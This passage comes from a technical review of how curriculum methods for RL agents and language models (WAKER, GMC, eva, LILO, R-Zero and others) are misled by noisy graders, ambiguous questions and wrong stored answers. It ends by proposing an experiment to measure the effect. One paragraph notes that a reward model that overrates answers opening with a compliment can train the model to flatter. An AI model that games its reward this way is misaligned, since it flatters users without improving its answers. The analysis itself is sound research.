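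Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, built a teacher called WAKER on this principle. Their agent first explores without rewards and trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It later learns particular tasks inside that model. WAKER picks a random environment 20% of the time and otherwise favours those where an ensemble of models disagrees most about the average next state.

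Rigter and colleagues prove that a policy trained in the world model has low regret if the model's errors are small enough. The guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical discount of 0.99, the bound multiplies the model's average error by 39,600, while regret can't exceed 100. The experiments are better evidence. In a block-sorting task, WAKER's agents scored 0.71 on the worst 10 of 100 random environments, compared with 0.40 for agents trained with domain randomisation. The environments differed in terrain, room size and blocks, so the results show that disagreement among models can guide a curriculum, but not that it can steer one away from noisy levels.

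WAKER requires training several predictive models, and the experiments took six days. It also requires an agent that explores well. When the agent acted at random, the sorting score was 0.01 with WAKER and 0 with domain randomisation.

Noise can still attract the teacher early on. If each model has seen its own 100 coin tosses, their estimates of the probability of heads will typically be off by about 0.05, and the models will disagree less only as they see more tosses. Hou and colleagues argue that methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore often waste much of their early exploration on noise. Agreement can also mislead the teacher, because models trained on the same data may share a mistake. Even a student that correctly predicts the result of every move in Sokoban may not know how to solve the puzzle.

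### Four groups of noisy labels

In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) compared several of these signals on tasks with known amounts of noise. They divided the ten classes in each of two image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), into groups of one, two, three and four. A program chose a group, received an image from it, and trained a classifier to predict the label.

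For each image, the experiment drew a fresh label at random from the classes in its group, so the classifier could learn only which group an image belonged to. The four groups had 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% irreducible label noise. Even a perfect classifier, which gives every class in the group equal probability, has an average loss of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39 on these groups, so a program that selects for high loss will keep choosing the last group.

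Their own signal, Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), compares each example's effect on the network with the direction in which the network has been changing. A gradient lists how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters, and momentum is a running average of recent gradients. Steady learning builds up momentum, while random pushes cancel. For each example,

GMC = (1/√d) × sum over the d parameters of |gradient × momentum / scale|,

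where the scale stops parameters with large gradients from dominating.

The table shows the classifier's total loss over training, measured equally on all groups and averaged over 20 runs. Choosing the groups evenly gives a loss of 1.00, and lower is better.

| Signal the program sought | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| High prediction loss | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Large gradient at the network's output | 1.13 | 1.34 |
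| Large gradient over the whole network | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Change in loss | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| GMC | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The program that sought high loss spent far too much of its training on the noisiest group. With GMC, it chose the four groups almost equally often, and once the classifier had mastered the noise-free group, it chose that one slightly less often than the noisy ones. GMC thus stopped the program from concentrating on the noisiest group but didn't make it avoid noise. The best result with GMC was 1% better than choosing evenly.

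GMC's formula ignores the sign of an update. If the coin and the buttons both moved the same parameter, the buttons would build up momentum in it, and the coin's updates of 0.25 and −0.25 would then get the same score as the buttons' updates. Blad and colleagues ignore the sign on purpose because they consider an example that opposes the current change as relevant as one that supports it. GMC can give a noisy level a low score only if the level mostly affects parameters that have stopped changing.

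Signals that resist noise can also do worse when there is none. In a second experiment, each image kept one arbitrary label that the classifier could memorise. On the digits, seeking high loss gave the best result, 0.92 compared with 0.96 for GMC. On the photographs, seeking changes in loss gave the worst result among these signals, 1.14. In the hill-climbing task without noise, Hou and colleagues' agent covered less ground than the one that sought disagreement. Rigter and colleagues found that choosing environments by the size of the disagreement worked better than choosing by how fast it was shrinking, with sorting scores of 0.71 and 0.64. Guarding against noise may therefore worsen results in a simulator known to have no randomness.

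### From labels to levels

Blad and colleagues also tried GMC with an agent that had to cross a chain of rooms to reach a goal. The agent saw only what was in front of it, so each turn brought something unpredictable into view. When its curiosity reward was prediction error, it spent much of its time turning. In the six-room version, this reward gave almost no advantage over having no curiosity reward, while agents rewarded by GMC still solved the task. A limited view can apparently mislead an agent the way random noise does, and GMC can help with that in a full reinforcement learning problem. But the agent was only choosing its actions, so the experiment did not test whether GMC helps a teacher choose levels.

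A teacher would have a harder task than the program that chose between the four groups. That program could return to each group thousands of times, whereas Sampling for Learnability has to judge 5,000 new levels from a few attempts each. GMC helps because it can score a single example, but one example from a noisy level is weak evidence of the direction in which the others would change the model.

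The labels also made it easy to measure learning, because every example came with the correct answer. A student in a maze gets only a reward, often at the end of the episode. Blad and colleagues compute GMC on a model that predicts observations, since a policy's own gradients carry little stable information before the student has found any reward. A teacher that used GMC would favour levels where the student is learning to predict what happens next, even if it isn't learning what to do. GMC also rewards memorising, so the teacher would still assign a coin level that the student could recognise by its scratches.

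Hidden facts would also mislead GMC. If a teacher supplied mostly heads levels for a while and then mostly tails levels, the student would keep changing its guess. Each change would build momentum in a new direction, which GMC would register as learning. The label experiment couldn't produce these swings because the odds within each group stayed fixed however often the program chose that group.

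## How often the problem arises outside purpose-built tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators that researchers built to contain hidden facts. Beukman and colleagues said in 2024 that this was true of their own experiments. They also said that stagnation from irreducible regret hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, because one policy can often do well on every level, which leaves no irreducible regret, and because current teachers measure regret imperfectly, which makes irreducible regret matter less. They expected the problem to matter more as regret estimates improve and researchers apply UED to more complex environments.

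### Little luck in the usual benchmarks

The claim that one policy can often do well on every task holds in the usual benchmarks. Procgen, JaxNav, Sokoban and the grid mazes have no random transitions, and a student that takes a wrong turn in a maze can usually walk back.

The claim about crude estimates is harder to accept. MaxMC and PVL both rank a T-maze above a maze that the student has never solved, so a teacher using either score would still choose the T-mazes. Errors in a score might help by spreading the teacher's choices across other levels, but Beukman and colleagues used exact regret, so they didn't test this.

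Researchers have since developed better estimates of regret, but they haven't tried them in environments where the forecast could be tested. Mead and colleagues tried theirs in deterministic mazes and Sokoban, and Monette's team tried exact regret in ordinary mazes, where there is little irreducible regret. The older scores also remained common. In 2025, Cho and colleagues still described PVL and MaxMC as the approximations of regret that existing teachers use.

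A related failure occurs in JaxNav, which was not designed to show it. PLR filled its store there with levels that the student had mostly mastered. But no published result seems to trace a teacher's choice of such levels to randomness or hidden factors in a standard UED benchmark.

### Where chance enters a language model's training

Language models provide a different kind of evidence because their training tasks come from ordinary use rather than from a study of regret. Here a level is a prompt, the student is the model, and a grader scores its answers. The grader may compare the final answer with a stored one, run tests on a program, or use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

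A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary. If one answer earns more reward than another, the model could learn to give it every time, so the difference is real regret rather than noise in the level.

A grader whose verdict changes from run to run is like the tossed coin. An ambiguous question is more like a fixed coin with scratches on the screen, because the model can memorise its answer. For example, a question might ask for the distance from Springfield to Portland when the stored answer is for one particular pair of cities. Memorising that distance doesn't help the model tell which cities the next such question means.

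A wrong stored answer involves neither randomness nor a hidden factor. The model can reduce regret to 0 by learning to repeat the mistake.

### The best answer minus the worst

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, introduced eva, which uses an estimate of regret to decide which prompts to rewrite. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and eva computes

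score = |baseline reward − highest reward|.

The baseline is the lowest reward in offline training, which uses answers written in advance, and the average reward in online training, where the model writes new answers as it learns. eva then draws prompts with probability proportional to their scores and generates variations of them. Like PAIRED's maximum, the best answer seen is a substitute for the best possible policy. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias, and expect the estimate to improve as the model improves.

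Noise in the grader biases regret scores upward, however good the answers are. Suppose the model writes four equally good answers, and the grader adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. On average, the highest of the four grades is 1.03s above the mean and the lowest is 1.03s below it. The offline score is therefore about 2.06s and the online score about 1.03s, even though the true regret is 0. With 16 answers, the offline score rises to 3.53s.

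For comparison, if a reliable grader gives good answers 1 and poor answers 0, and the model answers a prompt well 90% of the time, the expected gap between the best and worst of four answers is 0.34. Another prompt with four equally good answers would have the same expected gap if the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.17. Noise favours some prompts over others only if it differs between them. If it is the same for every prompt, it makes eva's choices more even.

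The normal-noise example treats each error as a new random draw, but eva's reward model is a fixed network that always gives the same answer the same score. Its errors therefore persist, and they may depend on wording. If it overrates answers that open with a compliment, the model being trained can learn to open with one. Training then removes regret that was real by the reward model's scoring, without improving the answers.

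Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with 10,000 prompts per round. They measured how often the model's answers beat a reference model's on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The table compares the results of offline training for different ways of choosing which prompts to rewrite.

| Choice of prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No rewritten prompts | 51.6% |
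| Even choice | 57.5% |
| Variance of rewards | 54.8% |
| Highest minus average reward | 60.0% |
| Highest minus lowest reward | 60.1% |
| Inverse of highest minus lowest | 52.3% |

Of the 8.5 points that eva gained, rewriting prompts at random accounts for 5.9 and its score for 2.6. The poor result for variance is odd, since variance and the gap between best and worst both measure spread. It may be because variance squares the differences. A prompt with twice the spread is twice as likely to be chosen under eva's score but four times as likely under variance, which concentrates training on the prompts with the widest spread. If these were also the noisiest, noise would explain the drop, but the experiment didn't measure noise. A win rate near 60% on 500 prompts also has a sampling error of about two points.

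eva's gains also grew with the quality of the reward model. This is what one would expect if grading errors misdirect the choice of prompts, but a better reward model also gives the student better feedback on every prompt. Ye and colleagues warn that "unlearnable, noisy or naïve prompts may hinder learning", and their method treats the reward model as an oracle.

### Choosing questions by success rate

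eva generates new tasks. Other methods only select from existing questions with stored answers, often by learnability.

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) have the model attempt each question in a candidate pool eight times, then train it on the quarter with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the question. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised test accuracy from 22.8% to 24.9% with one training algorithm, and reached 22.8% in about a third of the steps. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one small update is at most learnability multiplied by a factor that depends on the model.

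This is only an upper limit on the improvement. For a coin toss, the limit is as high as for any other question with the same factor, but the improvement is 0. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of asking a model how a coin has just landed.

Another of their results would fit this weakness. When they further trained a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, using the questions in its dataset that still had high learnability, it hardly improved. They suggest limited capacity, overfitting or forgetting as causes. Unreliable stored answers could also be a cause, because as a model masters the questions with reliable answers, those with unreliable answers make up a growing share of the questions it gets right half the time. Checking the stored answers to the selected questions would help distinguish these explanations.

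LILO also treats the success rate in eight attempts as the true rate. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, it has a 4% chance of failing at least three times, which gives the question nearly the top score. LILO measures the success rate again at every step, so these errors don't last as they do with MaxMC.

Making too few attempts can also make a hard question look impossible. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes that seeing no reward during training doesn't mean the model can't solve the question. Even 128 attempts may be too few. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) kept only maths problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, yet the same model solved some of them when its answers were sampled again.

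In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) train a small language model, the selector, to predict how much a student model's results on a question will vary before the student attempts it. The selector reads eight candidate questions and predicts √(p(1 − p)) for each, where p is the student's chance of answering correctly. The program picks the question with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The student then answers it 16 times, and the selector learns from the spread of those results.

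The random picks give the selector feedback on questions it scores too low, but it predicts a single number with no measure of uncertainty. On a collection of more than three million maths problems, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 44.5%, averaged over four runs. The selector generalises from a question's text, which is useful with so many questions but could also spread a mistake. If one style of question often has unreliable answers, the selector could learn to pick that style more often. Mahrooghi and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work.

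*ThinkPrior* (2026) represents uncertainty about the success rate explicitly. It describes each prompt's rate by a Beta distribution and averages over it to get

score = 1 − E[p^G] − E[(1 − p)^G],

which is the probability that G answers include both successes and failures. With eight answers, a prompt whose rate could equally be anything from 0 to 1 scores 0.78, while one whose rate is known to be 50% scores 0.99. The method thus favours prompts of known difficulty.

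This accounts for uncertainty about p but not for luck. As a model guesses more coin flips, the estimate of its 50% success rate becomes more certain, so the task's score rises.

### Wrong answers among the favoured questions

A wrong stored answer affects a question's score only if the model sometimes gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels active and calls labels the model can't produce inactive. A question with an inactive wrong label has a success rate of 0, so a teacher that uses learnability will skip it. If the model gives the wrong stored answer half the time, the question gets the top score and training reinforces the error.

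Systems that write their own questions face a further problem, because they may have no correct answer to compare with. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train one copy of a language model to write maths questions and another to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers agrees with that label, the question writer's reward is

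1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

less a penalty for repetition. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

A question with two equally natural readings can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward. Huang and colleagues argue that their filter improves quality because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question, but an even split passes the filter. A mistake that the solver makes often can also pass. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own filter, which measures agreement rather than correctness.

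R-Zero comes closest to directly counting wrong labels among the tasks a teacher favours. Huang and colleagues had a stronger model answer the questions and counted how often R-Zero's labels matched its answers. The table gives two of these counts for the four-billion-parameter version.

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
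| Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

By the third round, 37% to 51% of the labels were wrong, depending on which reference was used to check them. Both references can be mistaken, and on an ambiguous question a different answer isn't necessarily an error. Label accuracy clearly falls in both rows, but this doesn't show that the reward favors questions with wrong labels, because the questions were also getting harder. A solver saved after round 1 scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those from round 3. Harder questions would produce more wrong majority answers however the teacher chose them. Separating the two effects would require data that are missing here, such as the accuracy of labels on questions that the filter rejected or that an untrained model wrote.

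The harm from these labels is also uncertain. Maths performance peaked in round 3, when fewer than half the labels were right by Gemini's count, and dropped in round 4. A 0.6-billion-parameter version began to decline after round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors aren't the only cause, and suggest that training only on self-written material may itself be harmful. Removing the filter lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter removes easy and hard questions as well as noisy ones, so these drops can't be attributed to noise alone.

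Sundaram and colleagues found that a question can help a student learn even when its stored answer is wrong. Their system, SOAR, trains a student briefly on new questions and rewards the question writer based on how much the student improves on real problems it had been failing. Another language model judged that 63% of the questions that led to the student's advances were well-posed, but only 32.8% had fully correct answers.

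A question writer rewarded for learnability got 55% of the answers right, yet its students did worse on the real problems. Sundaram and colleagues think this is probably because its questions were far less varied. A question writer's share of wrong answers is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. Sundaram and colleagues also report that rewarding progress led to fewer ambiguous questions than the untrained model produced. This result supports testing students for progress, though doing so required training many students in parallel.

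*VisPlay* (2025) rewards a model that writes questions about images when about half of the solver's answers to a question agree, without checking them against true answers. *RISE* (2026) warns that such a reward may produce questions that seem difficult but are meaningless or impossible to answer from the image. It adds a supervisor that checks directly whether each question is well-formed and answerable. The supervisor shares its parameters with the solver, so both may miss the same flaws.

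### What a faulty grader does to the ranking

Several experiments in 2026 varied the noise directly, though they focused more on the student than on a teacher's choices. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a chosen share of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most test results stayed close to those with clean labels. Beyond that, the outcome depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong labels in maths and science, but on graph problems they got worse at 50%.

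*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, with 50% label noise, five newer training methods did no better than GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Training on clean data gave clearly better results. One of the five methods was DAPO, which Foster and colleagues describe as filtering out questions that the model always or never solves. Because the study compared whole algorithms, it can't isolate the effect of that filter, but its results provide no evidence that success-rate filtering protects against wrong labels.

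Noise can also be random at each attempt. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses programming tasks and flips test results with probability p, drawing new errors each time a prompt is repeated. This setup matches the tossed coin but doesn't cover graders that consistently make the same mistakes.

The theory in *Rate or Fate?* measures such a grader by

J = (chance that it accepts a right answer) − (chance that it accepts a wrong one).

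When J is above 0, noise mainly slows learning.

Grading noise that a student can tolerate may still mislead a teacher. Suppose a grader is wrong 20% of the time, so J is 0.6. If the model always answers a question correctly, its measured success rate is 80%, and the question's learnability score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 instead of 0. A reliably graded question that the model gets right 90% of the time scores 0.09, so it ranks below the question the model has already mastered.

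Suppose 10% of the questions in a pool have this grader, and the model has mastered those and solves all the others at least 90% of the time. With exact success rates, every badly graded question would rank in the top quarter of the pool. A teacher that trains the model only on that quarter would raise the badly graded questions' share of training from 10% to 40%. An experiment that chooses questions evenly would not show this effect.

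### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures whether a teacher picks noisy tasks more often than they occur in the pool. The tools for doing so already exist, and a direct test could work as follows:

1. Take a large set of questions with carefully checked answers and corrupt known parts of it. Some questions would get a grader that errs at random, some an active wrong label, some an inactive one, and some an ambiguous wording with either meaning equally likely to be the stored one.
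2. Train copies of the same model with different teachers: an even choice, learnability, the gap between best and worst rewards, a selector network, and measured progress.
3. At each stage of training, divide each type's share of the chosen questions by its share of the pool. A ratio above 1 means that the teacher favours that type.
4. Test every model on new questions with a reliable grader.

Two more groups would separate the harm caused by the choice of questions from that caused by bad feedback. In the first, the teacher would rank questions using noisy verdicts, while the student learned from correct ones. In the second, the teacher would use the correct verdicts, and the student would learn from the noisy ones.

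For systems that write questions, reviewers could check samples of accepted and rejected questions without knowing which were which. They would need about 700 questions in each group to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% one. The groups should also match in difficulty, since R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions got harder.

Because returns alone can't show whether a model's mixed results come from luck or inexperience, selecting questions by learnability should pick a growing share of randomly graded ones as the model masters the rest. A single count early in training could miss the problem, so that share needs to be measured throughout.
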